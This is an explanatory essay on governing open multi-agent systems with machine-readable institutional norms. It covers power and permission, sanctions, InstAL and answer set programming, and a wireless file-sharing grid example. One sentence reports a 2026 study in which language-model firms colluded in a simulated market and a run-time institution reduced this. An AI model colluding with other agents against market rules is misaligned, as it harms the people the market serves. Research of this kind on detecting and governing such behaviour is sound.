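# Governing Autonomous Agents with Institutional Norms at Run Time

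## Norms, institutions and agents that can disobey

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several autonomous programs, called agents, act in a shared environment and pursue their own goals. A firm that writes all the agents itself can program them to cooperate. In an *open* multi-agent system, cooperation is not assured, because agents built by different parties may join and leave, and the operator cannot see how they decide. Artikis and Pitt conclude in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems* that nobody can assume a common objective or a central controller, and that members may break the rules "by accident, necessity, or design".

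Researchers have addressed this problem with institutions, a technical term for explicit, machine-readable sets of rules that govern agents through their actions, without access to their code. According to De Vos (2025) in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the rules cover correct and incorrect actions, the obligations that follow from correct actions and the sanctions for incorrect ones, and the institution records all this in its internal state. Designers mostly wrote and checked such rules before a system ran. To govern agents at run time, a program follows events as they happen, works out what each agent may and must now do, and answers agents' questions while they are still deciding.

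### The rules of a small auction

An auction room might have a few house rules. A raised hand counts as a bid, but only from a registered bidder and only while the lot is open. Any adult may bid, but sellers may not bid on their own goods. Whoever holds the highest bid when the hammer falls must pay by five o'clock, and a buyer who misses the deadline loses a deposit.

A norm is a rule that permits, obliges or prohibits an action or a state of affairs. "Any adult may bid" is a permission, the rule about sellers is a prohibition, and the duty to pay is an obligation. An obligation needs a deadline so that a program can tell when it has been violated. Without a deadline, a buyer who has not paid could always pay later and would never be in violation. The obligation to pay begins when the hammer falls and ends when the buyer pays. If the buyer has not paid by five o'clock, the obligation is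 violated.

The rule about the raised hand is a counts-as rule, by which an observed event produces an institutional one. It neither allows nor forbids anything. Raising the hand is an exogenous event, an event in the world that a clerk or a camera reports to the institution, while the bid exists only inside the auction. The philosopher John Searle gave such rules the form "X counts as Y in the context C". Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, explain the form with a similar auction, in which a person who raises a hand attempts to bid and the institution's rules determine whether the attempt succeeds. Some counts-as rules only classify, such as the rule that bicycles count as vehicles. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* separates these from the auction case, where raising the hand creates a new fact, so a formal treatment has to represent change as well as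 meaning.

The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced a connective for this in 1996: A ⇒s B, which reads "in institution s, A counts as B". Governatori and Rotolo stress that the connection is defeasible, meaning that it holds normally and gives way to exceptions. Their exception is a person who raises a hand and scratches his head. In a defeasible logic one could write:

- raises hand, auction begun ⇒ bids
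- raises hand, scratches head, auction begun ⇒ does not bid

and rank the rule about scratching above the general one. To conclude that someone has bid, the program must find an applicable rule in favour and, for every applicable rule against, a stronger applicable rule in favour. Here it finds none, and the head-scratcher has not bought anything.

At any moment the auction has an institutional state. For example, the lot is open, bidder 7 is registered and holds the highest bid at 40 euros, and nobody owes money yet. Each of these facts is a fluent, meaning it can become true or false over time. Permissions, powers and obligations are fluents too, so the same events that change the price also change what people may do.

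### Power and permission

Power is the capacity to bring about an institutional change by acting. A registered bidder, for example, has the power to bid. Power is distinct from permission, and under the house rules a person can have either one without the other. A seller who has registered as a bidder has the power to bid on her own crate, but not permission. If she raises her hand, the price still rises and other buyers must beat her bid. An unregistered visitor has permission to bid, because any adult may, but he lacks the power, so raising his hand does not change the price.

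Artikis and Pitt distinguish three meanings of "can": physical capability, institutional power and permission. In their example of a committee vote, the chair has the power to close the ballot as long as voting is open, but gets permission only after ten units of time have passed. If the chair closes the ballot early, the closure still takes effect, but the chair may incur a sanction, which becomes a penalty only if someone objects. Human institutions have long separated power from permission in this way. In *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich cite canon law, under which priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers but lose permission to exercise them. They also give the converse example of smoking, which a person may have permission to do without any institutional power being involved.

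Sileno and colleagues observe that access-control software generally treats the two concepts as one. A database user either has a privilege or does not. With only that distinction, a designer must describe the seller's bid either as something that never happened or as something the rules allowed. A successful fraud takes effect even though the rules forbid it, so a system meant to detect fraud needs both concepts.

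Formal models also differ on what happens when an agent without power acts anyway. In Artikis and Pitt's committee, a vote from someone without the power to vote changes nothing. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) separates power from the practical ability to carry out an action. In its model, an action updates the institutional state whether or not the agent had the power to perform it, and power determines whether the action was legitimate. Under that convention, the visitor's raised hand might well change the record, and an auditor would then have to ask whether he was entitled to change it.

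### What goes on inside the bidder

An institution does not depend on how its agents reason, but its effect on them does. The classic design is the BDI agent, which has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. A BDI agent runs in a cycle. For example, a bidder perceives that the auctioneer has called 40 euros and updates its beliefs, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires include getting a crate of fish for under 50 euros and keeping its deposit intact. It chooses the crate as its goal and commits to a plan: raise a hand, raise it again if someone bids higher, stop at 50 euros, and pay before five o'clock. Then it acts, perceives the result and repeats the cycle. The commitment makes the plan an intention, so the agent keeps to it until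 it succeeds or finds a reason to drop it, rather than replanning from scratch at every call. A programmer can read the agent's beliefs and plans and see where a norm entered the decision.

A language-model agent instead uses a large language model to decide what to bid, and acts through tools. The surrounding program gives the model a text containing its instructions, the events so far and descriptions of the available tools, perhaps including one called "place bid". When the model generates a tool call, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next round. Bădică and colleagues consider this more flexible than choosing among plans written in advance, but less predictable and verifiable. The same prompt may produce different answers. A fact supplied in the prompt also leaves the model's underlying knowledge unchanged, whereas a BDI agent has a definite place to store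 a new fact.

*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) goes further and denies that language models are agents in the field's sense at all, because they lack persistent beliefs, explicit models of action and strategies for keeping commitments. That is fair about a bare model but much less so about a complete agent, since builders add memory stores and planning modules around the model, and Bădică and colleagues describe hybrids such as ChatBDI that put a language model inside a BDI skeleton. The more lasting difference for governance is that nobody can point to the step at which a language model took a norm in its prompt into account, although an institution outside the agent can at least judge the bid.

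### Preventing a violation or answering it

*Regimentation* makes a violation impossible by blocking the action. In an online version of the auction, the server could refuse any bid from a seller on her own lot. This works only for actions the system controls. In *Regulated MAS*, which credits Jones and Sergot with bringing the distinction into this field, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues give the example of a bank. Its software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Blocking can be very strong where the system's control extends to the physical world. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes a layer between agents' decisions and a building's equipment that checks each command and stops any that break the rules. He concedes that the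 checker is itself a model and will sometimes block or permit commands wrongly.

*Sanctioning* leaves the violation possible and attaches a consequence to it. The seller's bid goes through, the price rises, and the auction house keeps her deposit once it finds out. Unlike regimentation, sanctioning requires someone to detect the violation and a consequence that matters to the violator. According to Ghoroghi, sanctions are effective only insofar as agents value what the institution controls. A seller who left no deposit and never means to return has nothing to lose. Enforcement is the general word for regimentation and sanctioning, although Ghoroghi and some others use it only for detecting and punishing violations.

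Whether a system prevents violations or only penalises them affects agents' autonomy, because an agent that cannot violate a norm cannot weigh it. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint nobody can break looks less like a norm than like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. Suppose the winning bidder at an auction learns at four o'clock that the crate he bought is stolen. If the auction house only obliges him to pay by five, he can withhold the money, lose his deposit and explain himself later. If the house debits his account automatically, he has no choice, and the thief gets paid. The freedom to withhold payment also helps a bidder who simply prefers to keep his money. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes norm-aware agents as deciding whether to comply by considering their own goals, the penalty and the likelihood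 of enforcement, and their decisions may harm others. How much freedom to give agents depends on how often situations arise that the rule writers did not foresee, and on how much people trust the agents' judgement in those situations.

### What checking in advance can settle

Once the rules are formal, a program can test them before any agent arrives. The designer builds a design-time model, made up of the norms and a simplified world, and the program explores the states that events can lead to. A typical question is whether a bad state is reachable, such as an auction selling a lot to somebody who is not registered. If the house rules check registration only when a bidder raises a hand, a search would find that she can cancel her registration before the hammer falls and still win the lot. The program returns a trace, a sequence of exogenous events together with the institutional states they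 produce, and the designer can use it to see which rule to repair. Noriega and colleagues name two further questions of this sort: whether the rules conflict with one another, and whether agents could in principle satisfy them all at once.

A search can establish that a seller is able to bid on her own crate, but only records of the auction can show whether she did. The search also can't establish that its simplified model matches the real auction. If the camera system registers a wave as a bid, the auction will sell fish to someone who wasn't bidding, even if the rules are faultless. Ghoroghi draws a similar contrast between building-code software, which checks a design document once before construction, and populations of agents, whose daily decisions need continuous checks. Kampik and colleagues argue that norms written offline, however carefully, risk losing relevance in an open system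 because nobody can anticipate every eventuality at design time.

The formal rules can also be applied to a record of events. Artikis and Pitt gave a program their committee rules and a list of twelve events, from the opening of a session to its close, and it worked out who held which powers, permissions and obligations throughout. Two members voted for a motion and one against, which obliged the chair to declare it carried. The chair declared the opposite, and the program recorded a sanction. The list was written for a demonstration, but the program would have processed a report from a live meeting in the same way.

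### From a fish market to language models

The theory predates the software. David Makinson distinguished practical ability from institutional power in 1986, Searle set out his account of institutional facts at length in 1995, and Jones and Sergot published a logic of counts-as in 1996. The engineering began with the fish auction in Blanes, on the Costa Brava, where the auctioneer calls falling prices until a buyer says "mine". There, saying that word counts as a purchase. De Vos traces the Fishmarket, a software version of this auction, to Noriega's 1997 thesis, which modelled the market as a set of dialogues between people in fixed roles.

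From there came electronic institutions, which generalised the design to other kinds of business. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* lists four elements:

- a dialogical framework, which fixes the roles and the utterances that agents may exchange
- scenes, which are the separate activities, such as bidding or settling accounts
- a performative structure, which connects the scenes
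- normative rules, which attach consequences to actions

Designers drew electronic institutions in a tool called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI then ran them, using governors to filter agents' messages. De Vos contrasts this bottom-up method, which starts from conversations, with a top-down one that starts from norms. Her group's InstAL language takes the top-down approach. Industry took little notice of either method, and in 2022 Kampik and colleagues judged that industrial use of agent-programming technology was still in its infancy.

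Language-model agents have changed that, at least among researchers. In 2025 Bădică and colleagues warned that builders of such agents risked reinventing what was already known in the older field. Several works from 2026 deliberately return to that field. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds a governance framework on electronic institutions and related approaches. In a companion paper, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) test the framework and report that a run-time institution reduced collusion between language-model firms in a simulated market, where a written prohibition did not reliably do so. Joshi and Finin (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, evaluate obligations, and dispensations that waive them, in a logic engine outside the model. Counts-as rules have also returned. In *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for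 Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), text that passes review counts as validated knowledge. By September, *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) was describing a "modern revival".

Ghoroghi complains that the recent literature has rebuilt parts of the old theory largely without engaging with it, and cites the market experiment as one example. That seems unfair to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who explicitly base their design on electronic institutions. His more serious complaint is that the rebuilt versions lack the older field's results on incentive compatibility (when self-interested agents benefit from following the rules) and its proofs that no rules can achieve certain combinations of goals.

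## Writing an institution as events and states

Before a program can apply house rules like the auction's, a designer has to write them in terms that a computer can evaluate. The group behind InstAL, De Vos's top-down language, does this with events and fluents. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget, in *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*, define an institution as a tuple of five parts, ⟨E, F, C, G, Δ⟩:

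- E, the events that matter to the institution
- F, the fluents
- C, the consequence relation, which gives the fluents that an event starts and ends
- G, the generation relation, which gives the further events that an event counts as
- Δ, the fluents that are true when the institution opens

### Events, fluents and rules

The set E contains exogenous events, such as a raised hand, institutional events, such as a bid, and violation events, which mark that somebody has broken a norm. Each institutional action e has a violation event, viol(e), which occurs when somebody performs e without permission. The designer can add other violations, such as a buyer's failure to pay.

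Some fluents belong to the domain, for example "bidder 7 holds the highest bid". The rest are normative and take the same form in every institution. The fluent pow(e) means that event e can take effect, and perm(e) means that e can happen without a violation. An obligation, obl(e, d, v), means that e must happen before event d, or else violation v occurs. The auction's duty to pay would be obl(pay, five o'clock, default). The model treats any institutional action without permission as prohibited, so it has no fluent for prohibition. The designer therefore has to grant every permission explicitly, or innocent actions will count as violations.

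The relations G and C each take an event and a condition on the current state. G expresses counts-as. For example, if the lot is open, a raised hand generates a bid. C returns the set of fluents that start and the set of fluents that end. A bid of 40 euros might start "highest bid 40" and end "highest bid 38". Generated events happen in the same instant as the event that generated them, while changes to fluents appear only in the next state.

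### From one state to the next

The program handles one exogenous event at a time. Given the current state S, it works as follows:

1. Put the exogenous event into a set.
2. Add every event that G generates from an event already in the set, provided the rule's condition holds in S. An institutional action also needs its power fluent to be true in S.
3. Add viol(e) for every event e in the set that lacks permission, and add the named violation for every obligation whose deadline is in the set.
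4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.
5. Use C to collect INIT, the fluents that these events start, and TERM, the fluents that they end. Obligations that somebody has met, or whose deadline has passed, also go into TERM.
6. Compute the next state as (S \ TERM) ∪ INIT: remove what ended, then add what started.

The repetition always ends, because each round only adds events and there are finitely many to add. The loop has to include violations because they can generate further events, such as one that triggers a penalty.

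The model keeps power and permission separate by checking power in step 2 and permission in step 3. When the unregistered visitor raises his hand, step 2 generates no bid and step 3 adds no violation. The registered seller's raised hand produces both a bid in step 2 and a violation in step 3.

Step 6 also makes fluents persist, a property called *inertia*. A fluent that no event changes carries over into the next state, so the designer writes rules only for changes. If the same step both starts and ends a fluent, the fluent is true afterwards because the program adds INIT last.

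Persistence is inconvenient for facts that summarise other facts. "This phone is busy" might be true whenever the phone has a transfer in progress, and a designer who made it an ordinary fluent would need a separate rule for every way a transfer can finish. InstAL therefore also has *non-inertial* fluents, which the program discards after every event and recomputes from the new state.

### InstAL and answer set programming

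Designers write all this in InstAL with keywords close to English: *generates* for G, *initiates* and *terminates* for C, *when* for non-inertial fluents and *initially* for Δ. For example, this rule gives a phone permission to receive data once it has sent some:

`intSend(S) initiates perm(intReceive(S,X));`

Capital letters are variables, so the rule covers every phone S and every piece of data X. A translator then turns the specification into a logic program. Apart from some bookkeeping conditions, the rule becomes:

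`initiated(perm(intReceive(S,X)),I) :- occurred(intSend(S),I).`

The symbol ":-" means "if", and I is an instant. The translator adds rules that are the same for every institution, including one for persistence, which looks roughly like this:

`holdsat(F,J) :- holdsat(F,I), not terminated(F,I), next(I,J).`

Here "not" means that the program has no way to derive that the fluent ended.

The target language belongs to answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what a solution must satisfy and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. A solution, or *answer set*, makes every statement in the program true or false so that all the rules hold and nothing is true without support. The translated program requires exactly one exogenous event at each instant but may leave open which one. Each answer set therefore describes one possible trace, made up of a sequence of exogenous events,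 everything they generate and the state after each of them. Cliffe and colleagues report that the correspondence holds in both directions, so the solver finds every trace that fits the query and returns only traces that the institution could produce.

Solving time depends on how many exogenous events the designer leaves unspecified. According to *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011), a program with every exogenous event specified has exactly one answer set, and the time to compute it grows linearly with the number of instants. If some events are missing, the solver has to search through combinations of events, and the problem becomes NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

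### Questions a designer can ask

The simplest question is what state follows from a given sequence of events. Other questions concern all traces at once, such as whether some fluent ever becomes true or which sequence of permitted actions leads to a goal. InstAL cannot express these questions, so Hopton, Cliffe and colleagues (2010) added a query language in *InstQL*. A designer can also write the query directly as a logic program.

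Cliffe and colleagues give an example in which an agent who borrows money must repay it before leaving, or a violation called *nonpay* occurs. They used a solver to find every trace in which a loan begins and is never settled. With a single agent, Bob, the solver returned one trace of two events, in which Bob borrows and then leaves. The institution records the violation but has no further rule that could affect Bob after he leaves. They fixed this by linking it to a second institution with the power to fine him.

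A designer can also write down a sequence of events and its expected outcome, then check whether the rules produce it. Corapi and colleagues did this for a file-sharing institution in which all members except VIPs must share a block of data between downloads. Their test case had six downloads, of which only the last should have been a violation. The rule for recognising a download used the same variable for the downloader and the supplier, so it matched only people who downloaded from themselves. The specification also lacked the exception for VIPs and any definition of misuse.

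A learning program then proposed repairs. Its first proposal deleted the faulty condition, so everybody counted as downloading every available block at every instant. This passed the test because the designers had ruled out only four particular violations. They had to notice for themselves that the repair was absurd, by looking through the violations in its answer set. Once they required that no violation occur before the last download, the program found the right repair in 23 seconds.

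In *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions*, Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007) say that institutions will be really useful only when designers can prove properties for all possible encounters. Their method falls somewhat short of this because the number of instants the solver considers must be fixed in advance. If a search finds no bad trace of ten events, there could still be one of eleven.

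### The wireless grid

A larger example comes from mobile phones. Suppose thousands of football fans in a stadium want to watch a goal from another match. If each phone downloads the whole video from the base station, the network slows down and batteries drain. In a *wireless grid*, each phone downloads part of the file and passes it to its neighbours over wireless LAN. *Using A Normative Framework to Explore the Prototyping of Wireless Grids* (Balke, De Vos and colleagues, 2011) cites measurements on a Nokia N95 in which the two connections drew about the same power, but the local one received 5.115 megabits per second and the cellular one 0.193. Each bit therefore used far less energy over the local link. But sending also uses battery, so a selfish owner would rather receive chunks of the file and send none.

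In Balke, De Vos and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Run-Time Reasoning for Institutionally-Situated BDI Agents*, two handsets, Alice and Bob, share a file of four chunks. Alice's task is to download x1 and x3 from the base station, and Bob's is to download x2 and x4. Each download occupies the handset and the channel for four time steps. The handsets then exchange chunks under these rules, which leave out the conditions about busy handsets:

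- If Alice has a chunk and sends it, her action generates an institutional send by Alice and an institutional receipt by every handset that lacks the chunk.
- A receipt gives the receiver the chunk and ends its permission to receive any other.
- A send gives the sender permission to receive.
- A receipt without permission generates a violation called *misuse*, which ends the receiver's power to receive. This penalty does not survive into the live version of the model.

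Both handsets begin the exchange with permission to receive. The tables leave out the clock ticks during which a handset is busy. In the first trace, Bob receives twice and sends a chunk in between.

| Event | Alice has | Bob has | Permission to receive | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x1, x3 | x2, x4 | Alice, Bob | None |
| Alice sends x1 | x1, x3 | x1, x2, x4 | Alice | None |
| Bob sends x2 | x1, x2, x3 | x1, x2, x4 | Bob | None |
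| Alice sends x3 | x1, x2, x3 | All four | Alice | None |
| Bob sends x4 | All four | All four | Bob | None |

In the second trace, Alice sends both of her chunks before Bob sends anything.

| Event | Alice has | Bob has | Permission to receive | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x1, x3 | x2, x4 | Alice, Bob | None |
| Alice sends x1 | x1, x3 | x1, x2, x4 | Alice | None |
| Alice sends x3 | x1, x3 | All four | Alice | Misuse by Bob |
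| Bob sends x2 | x1, x2, x3 | All four | Bob | None |
| Bob sends x4 | All four | All four | Bob | Misuse by Alice |

When Alice sends x3, Bob has the power to receive it but not the permission. He gets the chunk, and the same event removes his power to receive. Sending x2 later restores his permission but not his power.

The last row is harder to defend. Alice sent everything she had before she received anything, but she still ends up with a violation because permission does not accumulate. Her two sends left her with the same permission she started with, and receiving x2 used it up. The two traces contain the same four sends and leave both phones with the whole file, but one has no violations and the other has two. Balke and colleagues acknowledge that strict alternation is unrealistic and suggest judging a handset's willingness to cooperate over a longer period.

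### What the traces showed

There are too many traces to inspect by hand. In the exchange alone, eight sends and a clock tick are possible at each step, which makes more than 387 million sequences of nine steps. For an earlier version of the grid, Balke and colleagues set the solver to keep only traces in which both handsets finish with the whole file. The shortest had nine steps, and there were 142,368 of them. When they also excluded violations and attempts that had no effect, the shortest traces had fifteen steps, and there were 5,280 of them. Every quicker way of finishing apparently involved a breach, so a handset that needs the file quickly has an incentive to break the rules even if its battery is full.

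Balke and colleagues concluded from the traces of the later version that the whole community benefits when agents follow the norms. They also found that a breach at the end of a trace goes unpunished, because the penalty takes away a power that the offender no longer needs.

In the example with two handsets, this gap makes the penalty ineffective. Each handset lacks only two chunks and cannot break the rule on the first, so any misuse happens on the last chunk it needs. Bob loses the power to receive just as he completes the file. With more chunks the penalty would matter, but breaking the rule on the final chunk would still have no practical consequence.

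The designers suggest that the gap may cause no problems if the participants never meet again. That seems wrong for a stadium full of strangers. If Bob takes x3 and leaves, Alice has to download x2 and x4 from the base station herself, which the grid was supposed to prevent. The designers also suggest that if the participants do meet again, others can apply the penalty then. This is reasonable, provided that somebody keeps a record and the handset cannot change its identity.

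The rules also allow some selfish behaviour without recording a violation. No rule obliges a handset to send, so Bob could receive x1 and leave without sending anything. A send also restores permission even if no other handset needs the chunk. With a larger file, Bob could send x2 repeatedly, receive a new chunk after each send, and keep x4 to himself. The norm would not deter him, though the battery used by sending might.

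### Who broke the rule

Alice causes Bob's first violation in the second trace by sending him x3. The model has an exogenous event for sending but none for receiving, so when Alice sends a chunk, the rules generate a receipt by Bob even if he doesn't want it. He can avoid this only by being busy at the time. In a larger exchange, Alice could get Bob expelled by sending him two chunks in a row.

Even if Bob agreed to the exchange when the handsets negotiated who downloads what, that agreement does not fix the order of sends, and his compliance depends on the order. A norm can guide an agent only if the agent can comply with it, and Bob may be unable to.

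The earlier version of the grid handles this better. There the receiver acts, by downloading a chunk from another handset, so a handset that lacks permission can stay within the rules by waiting. The supplying handset is passive and gets credit for sharing whenever another handset downloads from it. A handset whose chunks nobody wants could wait forever for permission, which is bad for its owner, but another agent's action would not put the owner in violation.

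An obligation would fit the purpose more closely than either version. Receiving a chunk could oblige Bob to send one before some deadline, and failing to do so would count as misuse. The violation would then follow from Bob's own failure to send, and the rule would also apply if he received one chunk and left. It would need an exception for the end of the exchange, when the other handsets already have every chunk.

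### The event calculus

The main alternative is the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published in 1986. Artikis and Pitt used it for their committee. It also has events that start and end fluents, and its central rule is that a fluent holds at time T if an earlier event started it and no event since has ended it. It differs mostly in how it handles time, counts-as and search.

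Events in the event calculus have times, and rules can do arithmetic with them. For example, the rule that lets the chair close a ballot after ten units of time uses the comparison T > T′ + 10. In InstAL, time is only the order in which events arrive. Because InstAL had no arithmetic, the grid's designers had to represent a busy period as a countdown, with extra fluents recording the order of the numbers. InstAL also needs an institution's events in a single fixed order, whereas a program based on the event calculus can process them out of order, which is useful when a report arrives late.

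InstAL is better suited to counts-as than the event calculus. Cliffe and colleagues say that the event calculus has no equivalent of their generation rules. That may be too strong, since a programmer could add rules to the event calculus that derive one event from another, but InstAL has them built in. In Artikis and Pitt's committee, a member's vote changes the tally directly if the member has the power to vote, without a separate institutional event in between. That works well for one action with one set of effects. A chain like the grid's, from a send to a receipt to a violation to a misuse to a loss of power, is easier to write when each link is an event that can trigger the next.

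The two also suit different questions. Artikis and Pitt describe the event calculus as mainly a tool for working out, from a record of events, what was true at each time. It does this efficiently, runs directly in the programming language Prolog, and does not need a complete list of agents and objects in advance. Answer set solvers do need such a list, which is a drawback in an open system, where new agents may join at any time. But they can search all traces of a given length for one that breaks a rule. Some versions of the event calculus also support planning and proof, so a designer who prefers it can still run such searches.

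The same rules can behave differently in InstAL and in the event calculus of Artikis and Pitt's tutorial. When a single instant both starts and ends a fluent, InstAL makes the fluent true afterwards, while the tutorial's axioms make it false. The grid depends on InstAL's behaviour. A download starts a four-step countdown in the same instant as a clock rule ends all existing countdowns. Under InstAL, the new countdown survives and the handset is busy. Under the tutorial's axioms, the new countdown would end at once. The handset could then never download again, because a download also removes its power to download, and the rules restore that power only when the countdown reaches one.

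## Turning the design-time model into a run-time model

The grid's design-time rules describe the whole scenario, because the solver that searches them has no other information. They fix how long a download takes, which channels are free and what happens to a handset that breaks a norm. In a live grid, the phones and the base station determine most of this. Balke, De Vos and colleagues therefore extract a smaller run-time model, which follows reported events and tracks what each handset may do. They outline the method in two pages in *On-line reasoning for institutionally-situated BDI agents*. A longer chapter in *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, and Norms in Agent System VII*, edited by Cranefield, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2012), prints all the rules, with those kept in the run-time model in bold.

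### Why the design-time model cannot govern a live grid

One of the two problems Balke and colleagues found is that the design-time model constrains agents more than the norms require. For example, an agent loses power after a misuse, and the model then ignores everything that agent receives. But real handsets broadcast their chunks, so Bob's phone can pick up whatever Alice's phone sends. Only Bob's own software could enforce the penalty, and Bob has no reason to install software that punishes him. The design-time model also fixes in advance that Alice downloads x1 and x3, whereas real users would negotiate who downloads what.

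The other problem is that the model contains artefacts of simulation. The grid has no real clock, so every reported event also counts as one tick, and a special clock event marks the instants when nobody acts. A download keeps a handset busy for four ticks. In a live grid, the length of a download depends on the signal and the load on the base station, but the number of ticks depends on how many events the handsets produce.

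This mismatch could put a compliant handset in violation. Suppose Alice has received one chunk from Bob and must send one before she may receive another. She finishes downloading x1 after only two ticks and starts on x3. The model still lists her as busy, so it ignores the second download and never records that she has x3. When she sends x3 to Bob, the model therefore doesn't count it. Her next receipt is then treated as a violation, even though she sent the required chunk.

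### The extraction, step by step

A designer can remove both problems in five steps:

1. Keep the norms and the domain facts they mention. The grid keeps its rules on permission to receive, along with the fluent that records who has which chunk.
2. Delete the rules that simulate the world, such as those for busy channels and the countdown of time. Delete any condition in another rule that refers to them.
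3. Delete assumptions that the world may break, such as the assumption that every chunk sent arrives.
4. Replace any penalty that works by removing an agent's power with a recorded violation that other agents can act on.
5. Leave the starting state blank until agents agree a contract.

Balke and colleagues carry out all of these except the third. They acknowledge that the design-time model assumes a network without failures, but they keep the rule that contains this assumption.

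The table shows what happens to some of the grid's rules. H is a handset, X and Y are chunks, and C and D are channels. The fluents `creceive` and `transmit` hold the countdowns for a handset and a channel.

| Design-time rule | Run-time rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `download(H,X,C) generates intDownload(H,X,C) if not busyChannel(C), …;` | `download(H,X,C) generates intDownload(H,X,C);` | The base station already prevents two downloads on one channel |
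| `intDownload(H,X,C) initiates creceive(H,4), transmit(C,4);` | Deleted | Real downloads vary in length |
| `intDownload(H,X,C) terminates pow(intDownload(H,Y,D));` | Deleted | The missing power only represented a busy phone |
| `misuse(H) terminates pow(intReceive(H,X));` | Deleted | The institution cannot stop a phone from picking up a broadcast |
| `intSend(H) initiates perm(intReceive(H,X));` | Unchanged | This is part of the sharing norm |
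| `initially downloadChunk(alice,x1);` | Filled in from the contract | Agents negotiate who downloads what |

The designers declared twelve fluents for the grid, not counting the permissions and powers that every institution has. The run-time model keeps two of them, which record the chunks a handset has and the chunks it still has to download from the base station.

Some deletions depend on each other. A handset regains its power to download only when the countdown ends. If a designer deleted the countdown but kept the rule in the third row, Alice could download x1, but no later download from her would be recognised.

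### Chunks that never arrive

Contrary to step 3, the designers kept a rule that treats every chunk sent as received. Suppose Alice sends x1 and interference destroys it on the way. The run-time model still records that Bob has x1 and has used up his permission to receive. If Alice sends x1 again, the model generates no receipt, because it already lists Bob as having the chunk. If she sends x3 instead and it arrives, Bob incurs a violation, even though x3 is the first chunk he has received from her.

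Step 2 strengthens this false assumption. The design-time rule included conditions that made a handset miss a broadcast if it was busy sending or receiving. Those conditions refer to the simulated countdown, an artefact of the design-time model, so the designers deleted them. The run-time model now counts every handset that lacks a broadcast chunk as receiving it.

The remedy is to make arrival an event in its own right:

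`receive(H,X) generates intReceive(H,X);`

The model would then record a receipt only when somebody reports one. Bob's phone can best report it, but Bob would rather not report it, since each report uses up his permission. The designer has to choose between a model that sometimes counts chunks against Bob that he never received and one that relies on his honesty.

The model handles downloads with a similar flaw, but this one is easier to fix. As soon as a transfer starts, the model counts the chunk as downloaded and ends the handset's permission to download it again. If Alice's connection drops halfway, the model still records the chunk as downloaded, and her second attempt is a violation. The base station could instead report completed downloads, and it has no obvious reason to misreport them.

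### Bob's violation in the run-time model

The trace in which Alice sends both of her chunks before Bob sends anything is almost the same in the run-time model. If every chunk arrives, the chunks, the permissions and the two violations are unchanged. The *misuse* event is gone, but the model still records Bob's receipt of x3 as an action without permission. The only other difference is that Bob keeps his power to receive.

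That makes no difference with a four-chunk file, but it does with a six-chunk file. Alice starts with x1, x3 and x5, Bob starts with x2, x4 and x6, and Alice sends all three of her chunks in a row. The design-time column treats the penalty as a permanent loss of power, as Balke and colleagues describe it, and leaves out the ticks during which a handset is busy.

| Event | Design-time model | Run-time model |
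|---|---|---|
| Alice sends x1 | Bob has x1 and loses permission to receive | The same |
| Alice sends x3 | Bob has x3, commits a violation and loses the power to receive | Bob has x3 and commits a violation |
| Alice sends x5 | Nothing changes for Bob | Bob has x5 and commits a second violation |
| Bob sends x2 | Bob regains permission but not power | Bob regains permission |

In a real grid, Bob's phone would now hold all six chunks. The design-time model records five chunks and one violation for him, while the run-time model records six and two. Removing his power in the design-time model also hides his later violations, because the model checks permission only for receipts it recognises. The run-time record would therefore be more informative to another handset deciding whether to cooperate with Bob. Whether the record deters him depends on how the other handsets use it.

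As printed in the full listing in Cranefield and colleagues, the design-time model's supposedly permanent penalty expels no handset. The listing includes a rule, absent from the shorter paper, that restores a handset's power to receive chunks two ticks after any receipt, with no exception for offenders. A handset that has just received a chunk is busy for those two ticks anyway, so the penalty has no effect.

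Expulsion would have caused problems even if it had worked. Balke and colleagues point out that in the earlier version of the grid, only one handset is responsible for downloading each chunk, so expelling that handset can leave the others with an incomplete file. Assigning each chunk to two handsets would protect the group, but it would double the number of expensive downloads. They also found that they could not expel an agent completely, because their formal model always recognises exogenous events, whoever causes them. Recording a violation instead avoids the first problem by letting the current exchange finish. Other handsets can then refuse to deal with the offender next time.

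### A contract as a new instance

The run-time model has general rules but no participants. The component that keeps the institutional state, the governor, holds these rules as a template. When Alice and Bob agree to share a file, they draw up a contract that lists their identities, the chunks, the channels they will use and who downloads what. The governor turns this into a domain file, which gives the possible values of each variable:

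```
Handset: alice bob
Chunk: x1 x2 x3 x4
Channel: c1 c2
```

It also turns the contract into a starting state. In that state, Alice has the task of downloading x1 and x3 and permission to do so, Bob has the same for x2 and x4, and each has permission to receive one chunk from the other. The template, the domain file and the starting state together make a new instance of the institution. If two other fans in the stadium agree to share a different file, the governor creates another instance, and their actions don't affect Alice and Bob's instance.

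This arrangement makes answer set programming more practical in an open system, because each contract supplies the complete list of agents and objects that the solver needs. However, a third handset cannot join halfway through without a new contract.

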